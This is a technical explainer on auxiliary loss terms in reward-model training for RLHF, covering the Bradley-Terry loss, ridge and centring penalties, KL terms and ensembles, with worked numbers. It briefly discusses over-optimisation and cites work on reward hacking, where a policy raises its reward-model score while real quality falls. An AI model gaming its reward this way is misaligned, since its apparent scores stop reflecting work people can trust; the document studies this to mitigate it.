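# Auxiliary Loss Terms in Reward-Model Training and Their Trade-off with the Preference Likelihood

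## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what an added loss term is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number r(x, y) that scores the output. Engineers fit it to human judgments so that the outputs people like get high scores. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then tune the language model, called the policy in this step, so that its outputs score well. Developers now also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, and rely on RLHF more for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

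Fitting the reward model means minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores disagree more with the human choices. Trainers often add a second quantity to the loss, called an auxiliary term, such as a penalty on large scores or on scores that rise with response length. The term gives the model a property that fitting the choices alone does not guarantee, but it usually worsens the fit to those choices.

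### The preference loss

The raw data are comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, most trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also apply to taste tests and sports results. Under this model the probability of a preference depends only on the score gap, Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

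The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Trainers look for the network parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns this into a minimisation, as Lambert derives in *Reward Modeling*, and each pair then contributes the loss

−log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score.

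Suppose the two scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives a 69% chance that a person prefers the first output. If the person chooses the first, the loss is 0.37 (in natural logarithms). If the person chooses the second, Δ is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. Training on the expected choice widens the gap, and training on the surprising one narrows it. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. When many people judge the same pair, these effects balance where the model's probability for the first output equals the share of people who chose it. If 8 out of 10 choose the first, the gap settles at log 4, about 1.39.

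Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the formula's assumptions about people. Every output has one fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias and picks whichever output then looks better, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. The paper also stresses how few comparisons there are per output. A public ranking of chatbots applied the same model to 130 systems with more than 1.7 million comparisons, but in reward modelling an output typically appears in only one. N outputs therefore yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each, so the network has to work from features that many outputs share.

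### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any constant C(x) added to all the scores for a prompt, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only in this way. They show that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective, so in theory the choice of constant does no harm.

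But it limits what a score means. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons support relative scores only when similar training comparisons connect the items or their features. Scores of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another may not show which output is better. Engineers therefore often fix a zero point after training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A centring term can serve a similar purpose during training.

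The loss also puts no upper limit on the gap. If every annotator made the same choice on a pair, the loss is 0.127 at Δ = 2, 0.0067 at Δ = 5 and 0.000045 at Δ = 10, and it keeps falling as Δ grows. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, which corresponds to a preference probability of exactly 1.

Such unanimity often occurs by chance. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair where 80% of people prefer one output, but the few labels collected all favor it. With three labels, this happens about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most pairs in a reward-model dataset get only one label, which is unanimous by definition.

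For a fixed list of items, Ford proved in 1957 that all the estimates are finite if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison with the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) builds on this result. Data in which each output appears once fail the condition, because all the winners can go in one group and all the losers in the other. A network is more constrained than a list because its scores share parameters, so widening one gap moves others. But if a network orders every training pair correctly, it can lower the loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1.

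*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the damage in an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.73, that single label favours the first option, and the fitted reward of the first minus that of the third goes to plus infinity. With probability 0.27, the label favours the third option, the difference goes to minus infinity, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses the third option, whose true reward is zero.

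Real preferences are far less lopsided than that. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, that rate would mean about 84% of people choose the more popular output, which corresponds to a true reward gap of roughly 1.6.

In practice, the gaps stay finite because training stops. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the underfitting of reward models is part of what makes RLHF robust, since the scores never reach the extreme values that maximizing the likelihood would push them toward. With early stopping, however, the size of the gaps depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, whereas an auxiliary term limits it explicitly.

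### The penalised objective

Nearly all the methods in this area minimise some version of

L(θ) = −(average of log σ(Δ) over the training pairs) + λ · A(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, A is the auxiliary term and λ ≥ 0 is its weight. The term can depend on the scores, on the predicted preference probabilities, or on activations inside the network. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), for example, adds a penalty on differences between the score at an intermediate point in an output and the score at its end. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deals with labels that come in several grades of preference, and adds a squared penalty on the thresholds between grades so that they cannot grow without bound and a finite optimum exists.

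At a minimum of L the two slopes cancel, so any small change in θ that would improve the fit raises λA by the same amount. A term therefore lowers the training likelihood when it opposes something the choices determine. When it acts only on something they leave open, such as the constant C(x), it need not, in principle, lower the likelihood at all. A worse fit to the training pairs can also help. If one label has made a gap very large, shrinking that gap may well raise the probability that the model gives to choices outside the training data.

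A penalty of this kind is a soft constraint, because the model can violate it but doing so raises the total loss. The hard version minimises the preference loss subject to A(θ) ≤ c. The limit c has the units of the term itself (for example, "mean squared score at most 4"), whereas λ is the increase in preference loss that offsets a one-unit decrease in the term.

The two versions match when the loss and the term are both convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. As the limit c is loosened, the best achievable loss never rises, and each further unit lowers it by no more than the last. If the curve of best loss against c has slope −λ at the chosen c, one more unit of allowance would cut the loss by about λ. Suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty of λ per unit of A. Moving A below c reduces the penalty by λ per unit but raises the loss by at least that much, while moving it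 above c adds λ per unit and lowers the loss by no more than that, so the minimum is at c. If the limit was so loose that it changed nothing, the curve is flat there and the matching weight is zero.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the theorem behind this picture (the matching λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint) and show by example that it can fail without convexity. Their example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, and the solution is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x, and no λ gives π/6. For any λ below 1 the solution is π/2, which violates the constraint. For any λ above 1 it is 0, which makes sin x much smaller than the constraint requires.

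The preference loss is convex in the scores but generally not in the parameters of a deep network, so the correspondence is only a guide for reward models. How much this matters depends on the term's purpose. Ramirez and colleagues criticise the use of penalties for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that penalties may be better suited to soft preferences and regularisers. Most auxiliary terms in reward modelling are of this softer kind. For example, the mean squared score does not need to be exactly 4.

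### KL divergence, on the reward model and on the policy

Several auxiliary terms measure how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

with the sum running over all outcomes i. Let P give a 90% chance to the first of two outputs being preferred and 10% to the second, and let Q be an even split. Then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If P were also an even split, the divergence would be zero. The order matters: KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.51 for the same two distributions. As P approaches certainty, the first version levels off at log 2 ≈ 0.69 while the second grows without limit, so the two make quite different penalties.

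*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a KL divergence as an auxiliary loss term. Its reward model outputs a distribution over the preference probability, and the term penalizes that distribution for diverging from a prior. The term's weight falls as the model is given more example comparisons.

A different KL penalty is far better known, and it belongs to the third step of RLHF. There the policy π maximises

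(average score of the outputs of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this step. The reward model is already finished at that point and its scores do not move. The penalty restricts how far the policy's outputs may drift, whereas an auxiliary term in the sense used above acts earlier, on the reward model while engineers are still fitting it.

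The later penalty cannot fully make up for a badly fitted reward, because the reference model constrains the policy less as the fitted preferences become more one-sided. In the optimal policy, the odds of the worse output against the better one equal their odds in the reference model times e^(−Δ/β). If the reference model produces both equally often and β = 1, a gap of 1.6 makes the worse output a fifth as likely as the better one, and a gap of 10 makes it less than one twenty-thousandth as likely. An infinite gap rules it out whatever the value of β, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out.

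### Over-optimisation

When a policy trains against a reward model for long enough, its score keeps rising while the real quality of its outputs falls. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first, then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the smaller models were trained on more labelled pairs, the large model's score peaked higher and declined less. Adding a KL penalty during policy training had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the quality reached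 at a given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter judge and a hard limit K on the policy's KL divergence. The gain in real quality grew roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of training comparisons. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%. This is one reason to look for better ways to fit the reward model as well as buying more labels.

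Some papers also use "over-optimisation" for a reward model that fits its training pairs too closely. This is usually called overfitting, and Zhu and colleagues distinguish it from over-optimisation. Overfitting appears as a rising loss on held-out comparisons, before any policy has trained on the scores.

Auxiliary terms differ in what they restrict:

| Kind of term | What it restricts |
|---|---|
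| Penalty on the scores | How large the scores, and so the gaps, can grow |
| Centring term | The zero point of the scores |
| Margin term | The distance between the two scores in a pair |
| Divergence toward a prior over reward functions | How far the fitted beliefs about the reward move from the initial ones |
| Divergence toward a prior over preference probabilities | How confident the predicted preferences become |
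| Divergence on the internal representation | How much information about the input reaches the score |
| Penalty on named features | How closely the scores follow length or another chosen feature |
| Policy-based term | Which policies the fitted reward would produce |

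## How a penalty on the scores changes the fitted preferences

The simplest auxiliary term is a squared penalty on the scores or on the gaps between them, which statisticians call a ridge penalty. They studied it mostly on tournaments, where a fixed set of competitors meets repeatedly, and much of what follows comes from that setting. It carries over to reward models because training one is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But reward-model datasets have less repetition, since an output usually appears in only one comparison.

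### The condition at the optimum

Take one pair of outputs that many people have compared, and let w be the share who chose the first. The average loss, with a penalty on the gap, is

L(Δ) = −w log σ(Δ) − (1 − w) log σ(−Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²

The half is there only to cancel the 2 that appears when the square is differentiated. The slope of the whole expression is σ(Δ) − w + λΔ, and at the minimum it is zero:

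w − σ(Δ) = λΔ

The fitted probability equals the observed win rate when λ = 0. A penalty makes it lower than the win rate by λ times the gap between the two fitted scores.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. These are the answers for an output that won 9 comparisons in 10, and for one that won all 10:

| λ | 9 in 10: gap | 9 in 10: probability | 10 in 10: gap | 10 in 10: probability |
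|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 3.36 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 1.63 | 0.84 |

As a check on one entry, the logistic function at Δ = 1.24 is 0.776, which is 0.124 below the win rate of 0.9. This gap equals 0.1 × 1.24.

For the unbeaten output, the condition becomes 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ. As Δ rises from zero, the left side falls from 0.5 toward zero and the right side rises from zero, so the two sides are equal at exactly one finite gap. A weight as small as λ = 0.001 barely changes the gap for the 9-in-10 pair, but it reduces the unbeaten output's gap from infinity to about 5.

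A ridge penalty also guarantees a unique finite solution for a whole list of items, whatever the outcomes were, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Ford's condition on who beat whom is then no longer needed. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses the penalty for this reason. It fits scores to comparisons that form a tree. A tree has no loops, so some ordering always agrees with every result, and the scores would diverge without the penalty. The paper's results were level for summed-loss weights up to 1 and got worse above 1.

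For a neural network, the loss is not convex in the parameters, so the minimum is no longer guaranteed to be unique, but the penalty still limits the score gaps Δ. A network that gives every output the same score has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per pair and no penalty on the gaps. The best network's total loss is no higher, so its average penalty, the mean of (λ/2)Δ², cannot exceed 0.69. The root-mean-square gap is therefore below 3.8 at λ = 0.1 and below 12 at λ = 0.01.

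A pair with a single label has a win rate of 1, just like the 10-in-10 pair. If a network could set each gap independently, then at λ = 0.1 it would give every training pair the same gap of 1.63, whether the pair is a near tie or an obvious choice. The network can separate these cases only through features that many pairs share, because a near tie will resemble other pairs on which the labels went the other way.

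The penalty also shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At λ = 0.1, an output that won 6 in 10 comparisons keeps 71% of its unpenalised gap (0.29 out of 0.41), while one that won 9 in 10 keeps 57%. The logistic curve is flatter at large gaps, so reducing a large gap lowers the likelihood less than reducing a small one by the same amount.

Penalty weights from different papers are comparable only after adjusting for their conventions. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) includes the factor of ½ in the penalty, while *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) omits it, which doubles the effect of the same weight. Both papers sum the loss over comparisons, whereas reward-model code usually averages it. With ten comparisons, a weight of 0.1 on the average equals a weight of 1 on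 the sum. Penalizing the two scores separately, instead of penalizing their gap Δ, places them at +Δ/2 and −Δ/2, so the penalty acts on the gap with half its nominal weight.

### The penalty as a prior

The ridge penalty is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the gap when we look for the most probable gap given the labels. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we believe the gap Δ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance v. The log of that density is −Δ²/(2v) plus a constant. By Bayes' rule, the log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, again up to a constant. The most probable gap therefore minimises the summed loss plus Δ²/(2v), where the second term is the ridge penalty with λ = 1/v.

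The choice of weight therefore reflects an assumption about how large gaps usually are. A weight of 1 on the summed loss corresponds to assuming that about two thirds of gaps lie between −1 and 1. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers corresponded to a typical gap of roughly 1.6, and a prior with that standard deviation gives λ = 1/1.6² ≈ 0.39. Under that weight, a single label produces a gap of 0.80 and a predicted probability of 69%. That seems a fair reading of one person's opinion, and is far from the certainty the unpenalised fit would assign.

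The ridge estimate keeps the peak of the posterior but not its width, so 3 wins in 3 comparisons and 85 wins in 100 each produce a single number, with no indication of which estimate is less certain. Methods that keep a full distribution over rewards need a divergence term instead of the squared penalty.

Varin and Firth tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters by simulating tournaments of 20, 40 and 60 competitors, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. They fitted strengths to between 20% and 80% of the games and predicted the rest, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. Ridge estimates, with λ estimated from the data, predicted best throughout. With 20 competitors and few games, plain maximum likelihood did worse than a forecast made without the competitors' strengths. The results changed little when the true strengths came from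 much heavier-tailed distributions, so that a few competitors stood far above or below the rest. This is good evidence that shrinkage helps when data are thin, though the simulated strengths were always symmetric around the value toward which the penalty shrinks the estimates. The test did not include a group of competitors who were both rarely observed and unusually strong.

### The penalty as invented comparisons

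Glickman describes the same shrinkage in the units of the data. He adds δ invented wins and δ invented losses, which he calls pseudo-games, to the record of every pair, and then fits by ordinary maximum likelihood. δ can be a fraction. With one real win and no other information, the fitted probability becomes (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). An analyst who thinks one win should give a probability of 99% needs δ = 1/98, and one who thinks it should give 67% needs δ = 1.

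In Glickman's other version, every competitor wins ρ games and loses ρ games against a phantom player whose strength is fixed at zero. These games pull each score toward zero. They also fix the zero point of the scale, which pseudo-games between competitors cannot do because they depend only on differences in strength.

A series expansion links the invented results to the ridge penalty. The invented results add δ · log[p(1 − p)] to the log-likelihood, where p = σ(Δ), and near Δ = 0 this is approximately a constant minus δΔ²/4. Matching that to a ridge penalty of (λ/2)Δ² gives λ = δ/2, so a summed ridge weight of 1 has about the same effect as two invented wins and two invented losses. For 3 wins in 3 comparisons, the invented results give 5 in 7, or 71%, and solving the ridge problem exactly also gives 71%. The match weakens at large gaps, where the ridge penalty keeps getting steeper while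 the penalty from invented results grows only linearly. For 10 wins in 10, the invented results give a gap of log 6 ≈ 1.79, against 1.63 for ridge.

Glickman tried all three methods on the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which had 30 teams and 2,430 games. Cross-validation chose δ = 1.26 and ρ = 40. The phantom setting amounts to 80 invented games per team on top of the 162 real ones, and the pseudo-game setting to about 73. Here is the effect on Milwaukee, the strongest team in every fit, and Colorado, the weakest:

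| Fit | Milwaukee | Colorado | Gap | Chance that Milwaukee wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.386 | −0.979 | 1.37 | 80% |
| Ridge | 0.240 | −0.580 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Pseudo-games | 0.263 | −0.643 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Phantom player | 0.258 | −0.629 | 0.89 | 71% |

The unpenalised estimates were already finite in this case, so the penalty's only benefit was better prediction of held-out games. It shrank the teams' scores fairly evenly because the teams had all played about equally often. Among the teams whose fitted strengths Glickman lists, those well away from average kept between 59% and 66% of their unpenalised score under ridge.

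Even so, Toronto and Philadelphia, both near the top, changed places. Toronto was just ahead without a penalty (0.347 to 0.344) but behind in all three penalised fits. A penalty can change the order because it weakens the correction for opponents' strength. As λ grows very large, each score approaches a multiple of wins minus losses, regardless of who the opponents were. The equivalent in preference data would be an output that scores well because it was compared with poor ones.

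Where the invented results are added can also matter. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four objects. Object 1 beat object 2 in two games out of three and won its only game against object 4, and object 4 beat object 3 in two games out of three. Objects 2 and 4 never met. Adding 0.1 wins and losses to every pair ranks object 2 above object 4, but adding 0.5 ranks it below. Yan instead adds results only to pairs that have met. The estimates are then finite as long as some chain of comparisons links every object to every other, and the order in the example stayed the same for every amount from 0.001 to 2.

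### Uneven shrinkage

The baseball teams had played similar numbers of games. When the numbers differ widely, a penalty that applies once per output affects the rarely compared ones far more. Suppose several outputs have each been compared with one common opponent whose score is zero. With summed losses, an output with n comparisons and win rate w satisfies n(w − σ(r)) = λr, where r is its score. The evidence on the left grows with n, and the penalty on the right does not. With λ = 1:

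| Record | Raw win rate | Score without penalty | Score with penalty | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | infinite | 0.88 | 71% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 1.73 | 1.61 | 83% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 74% |

An output that won 3 of 3 comparisons has a higher raw win rate than one that won 85 of 100, but a lower penalised score. The penalty can also reverse the order when both outputs have losses, as it does for one that won 4 of 5 and one that won 75 of 100. An unbeaten output would need ten wins to overtake the one that won 85 of 100.

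Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on what the rarely compared outputs are like, which cannot be determined from three labels. Suppose nine in ten of them would win 60% of the time over many comparisons, and one in ten would win 95% of the time. The ordinary ones win three out of three with probability 0.22 and the strong ones with probability 0.86. Among outputs with a perfect record, 69% are ordinary ones that got lucky, and the average true win rate is 71%, which happens to equal the penalised estimate. Ranking such outputs below one with 85 wins in 100 is therefore correct on average, and a policy trained on the unpenalised scores would be optimising mostly for lucky results.

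But no output in this example has a true rate of 71%. The estimate is too high for the ordinary outputs and much too low for the strong ones. This does limited harm if the strong outputs are scattered at random, but a lot if they have something in common, such as answering questions in a less widely spoken language or concerning a medical danger that few prompts mention. People may agree almost completely about these cases, but the penalty still makes the fitted preference mild because the dataset contains few of them. The solution is to collect more labels of that kind, since 30 wins out of 30 would raise the fitted probability to 92%. Lowering λ for everything would restore the strong preference, but it would also restore strong preferences that come from lucky streaks.

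How much of this happens in a reward model depends on how engineers write the penalty. If the code adds (λ/2)Δ² for every training pair, an output or feature that appears in more pairs is also penalized more often. The count n then multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels. With λ = 0.1 per comparison, winning 3 of 3 comparisons gives a score of 1.63 and winning 85 of 100 gives 1.06, so the result with less evidence still ranks higher. A per-pair penalty therefore limits extreme scores but does not discount those based on few comparisons. A penalty on the network's parameters, known as weight decay, gives results closer to those in the table. In a linear model, it penalizes each feature's coefficient once, whether the feature appears in 3 pairs or 100, so the rarer feature's coefficient shrinks more.

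### What smaller scores do to the policy

The earlier formula for the odds between two outputs in the optimal policy follows from a more general one, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. For a single prompt, one maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

with the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. At the maximum, changing any one probability slightly must have the same effect per unit as changing any other. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same constant for every output, and rearranging gives

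π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy depends on the scores only through r/β. Halving all the scores therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) states that multiplying the reward and β by the same constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. β acts as a temperature, and the higher it is relative to the scores, the closer the policy stays to the reference model.

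Suppose the reference model produces two outputs equally often, their scores differ by 2.20, and β = 1. The optimal policy then produces the higher-scoring output 90% of the time. If a penalty halves the difference to 1.10, that share drops to 75%. The ranking of the two outputs stays the same, so the reward model's accuracy doesn't change on any test set that only checks which output scores higher. A system that samples several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one would also behave as before.

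Engineers usually tune β anyway, so they can undo uniform shrinkage without knowing it was there. But no single β can restore both a gap that kept 71% of its size and one that kept 57%. Once β is tuned, a ridge penalty affects the final policy mostly through this uneven shrinkage, and also by removing infinite gaps that no β could have reduced.

A penalty on the scores does not correct a wrong ranking. In the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues, a single unlucky label gave a worthless option an infinite margin over the best one. Penalising that gap with a summed weight of 1 reduces the margin to 0.40. A policy that always picks the top-scoring option still picks the worthless one, but a KL-penalised policy with β = 1 and an indifferent reference model picks it only 1.5 times as often as the best option.

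The equivalence between scale and temperature holds at the optimum, but policy training may stop well short of it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the scores vary little across the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter and so raises this bound by a factor of about 1.6. This is true even for a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. The effect is often smaller in practice because, as Razin and colleagues note, engineers commonly normalise the scores before training the policy.

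Some algorithms already normalise the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's policy no longer follows the exponential formula. Halving all the scores leaves the normalised scores unchanged, so β has the same effect as before. In groups of two, the higher-scoring output gets +1 and the other gets −1, so shrinking some scores more than others makes no difference unless it changes which output scores higher.

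Two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can also produce different true rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies replacing the reference model with the current policy at intervals during training. In theory, training against k successive reference models is equivalent to dividing β by k. In the experiments, the reward-model scores matched, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with the lower β. Shrinking the scores might likewise produce a different true reward from raising β, even if the reward-model scores matched.

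### An earlier case from control tasks

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) uses a squared penalty on rewards for a different purpose. Its tasks involve simulated robots that walk, hop, lift a cube or move a can, and people compare short segments of behaviour. The usual approach fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning on it, but Hejna and Sadigh train only a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. For a fixed policy, each Q-function implies exactly one reward function, in which the reward of a step is its Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. They sum these implied rewards over each segment's steps, put the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjust the Q-function until the implied preferences match the human ones.

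Without a penalty, training may never converge. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged when the segments are equally long, but it changes the Q-function. The method alternates between fitting the preferences and improving the policy, and each improvement can raise the Q-values. Since the constant doesn't affect the preference loss, nothing lowers them again.

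Hejna and Sadigh therefore add λ times the average squared implied reward. In the tabular case, where every state and action has its own entry, this makes the loss strictly convex, so exactly one reward function minimises it. The target reward then stays the same in each round of fitting while the policy improves, and they prove that the procedure converges to the optimal policy for that reward. The proof requires the penalty to cover all states and actions. In practice they apply it to unlabelled behaviour as well as to the compared segments, so it pulls the implied rewards of both toward zero.

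The penalty was essential. Setting λ = 0 cut the normalised score from 73.6 to 10.4 on a hopping task, from 59.9 to 4.9 on walking, from 87.2 to 52.6 on lifting and from 57.6 to 13.8 on moving a can. The exact value of λ mattered much less, and in many cases only large changes affected performance. The experiments used 0.5 for locomotion and 4 for the robot arm.

These drops are far larger than one should expect from removing a ridge penalty in ordinary reward modelling, where the scores are final before the policy starts to train, so a constant that drifts while the reward model is being fitted cannot disrupt policy training. The ablation also removes both the limit on the size of the rewards and the choice of their zero point. The researchers' explanation for the collapse, that implied rewards keep rising and the Q-values explode, involves both effects.

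## Terms that fix the zero point of the scores

Comparisons do not determine the constant C(x) in each prompt's scores, so engineers add a centring term to fix only that constant. A ridge penalty, by contrast, acts on the gaps between scores.

Often there is no need to fix the zero point. A system that samples several outputs for one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one uses only the differences between scores. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt also cancels in GRPO. The zero point matters when a system compares scores across models or prompts, or combines them with another quantity.

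### Where the constant causes trouble

Engineers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. Suppose three models score outputs A and B for the same prompt. Models 1 and 2 both give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, while model 3 gives A −1 and B 0. The median score is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the ensemble ranks A higher, as most of the models do. Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores and subtracting 10 from both of model 2's leaves each model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the medians become −1 for A and 0 for B. The ensemble now ranks B higher, as only model 3 does, because model 3 supplies both medians.

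The minimum fails in a similar way, because with large enough offsets it always comes from the model with the lowest constant. The offsets don't change the difference between the means, so A's average exceeds B's by 1/3 in both cases. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) say in *Helping or Herding?* that they added a centring term because medians and minimums fail in this way.

A single reward model can run into trouble too, if engineers mix its scores with something else. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, introduced, used a preference reward model alongside a second model that estimated whether a response broke any of a list of rules. One version sampled eight responses and ranked them by

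σ(preference score − average preference score on validation data) × (rule score)

where the rule score is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the response followed each rule. Suppose one response is 1 above the validation average with a rule score of 0.7, and another is exactly at the average with a rule score of 0.9. The products are 0.51 and 0.45, so the first response wins. If the reward model happens to add 3 to every score for this prompt, the products become 0.69 and 0.86, and the second wins. The logistic function is nearly flat at high scores, so the rules now decide almost everything.

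In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's developers normalised the preference reward and the rule reward, each with a running mean and standard deviation, and then added them. Subtracting the mean removes a constant that all prompts share, but not one that varies between prompts. If preference scores have variance 1 within a prompt and the constants have variance 8 across prompts, the overall standard deviation is 3 instead of 1. Dividing by 3 makes the preference gaps a third as large, relative to the rule reward, as they would be if the constants did not vary.

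### From labels of poor outputs to a squared sum

Glaese and colleagues used an extra human judgment to set the zero point. Raters could mark all the responses in a comparison as low quality, and an auxiliary term then pushed those responses' scores below zero. This term need not conflict with the main loss, which used a softmax, the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two outputs, and doesn't change when all the scores fall by the same amount. They found that this term, together with another that predicted whether cited evidence supported an answer, improved preference modelling.

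Eisenstein and colleagues need no extra labels. They penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

L = −(average of log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) + η · (average of (r⁺ + r⁻)²)

where r⁺ is the chosen output's score, r⁻ is the rejected output's and η is a small positive weight. Their printed formula differs from this one in a way that could mislead anyone who copies it. It adds the squared sum to the log-likelihood, which training maximises, so taken literally it would reward large sums and send the constants to infinity. The paper describes the term as pulling the sum toward zero, so it must be a penalty, subtracted from a likelihood or added to a loss.

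Take the pair from the first section, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Their sum is 1.6, so the penalty before weighting is 2.56. Subtracting 0.8 from both gives 0.4 and −0.4, and the penalty disappears while the gap stays the same. A ridge penalty on the two scores would not disappear, because

r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)²

and the centring term keeps only the first half of this. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on feedback, offers the same term as an option and recommends a weight of 0.01.

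The resulting zero point is only the midpoint of whichever outputs were in the data. Two excellent answers to an easy question and two wrong answers to a hard one both end up centred on zero, whereas Sparrow's term would push the wrong answers below it. Centred scores therefore still don't show which of two answers to different prompts is better. Centring does give all members of an ensemble the same convention for zero, which is necessary for taking a median or minimum of their scores.

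Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly the same across seeds. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Differences in zero point can't explain this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which output it ranks first. The models make different errors, and ensembles of five were more robust than single models. Using the minimum of an ensemble's scores worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, even with centring.

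### What pairwise centring costs

Centring the scores lowers the preference likelihood when raters compare three or more outputs for one prompt, but not when they compare a single pair and the network can freely choose the constant added to both scores.

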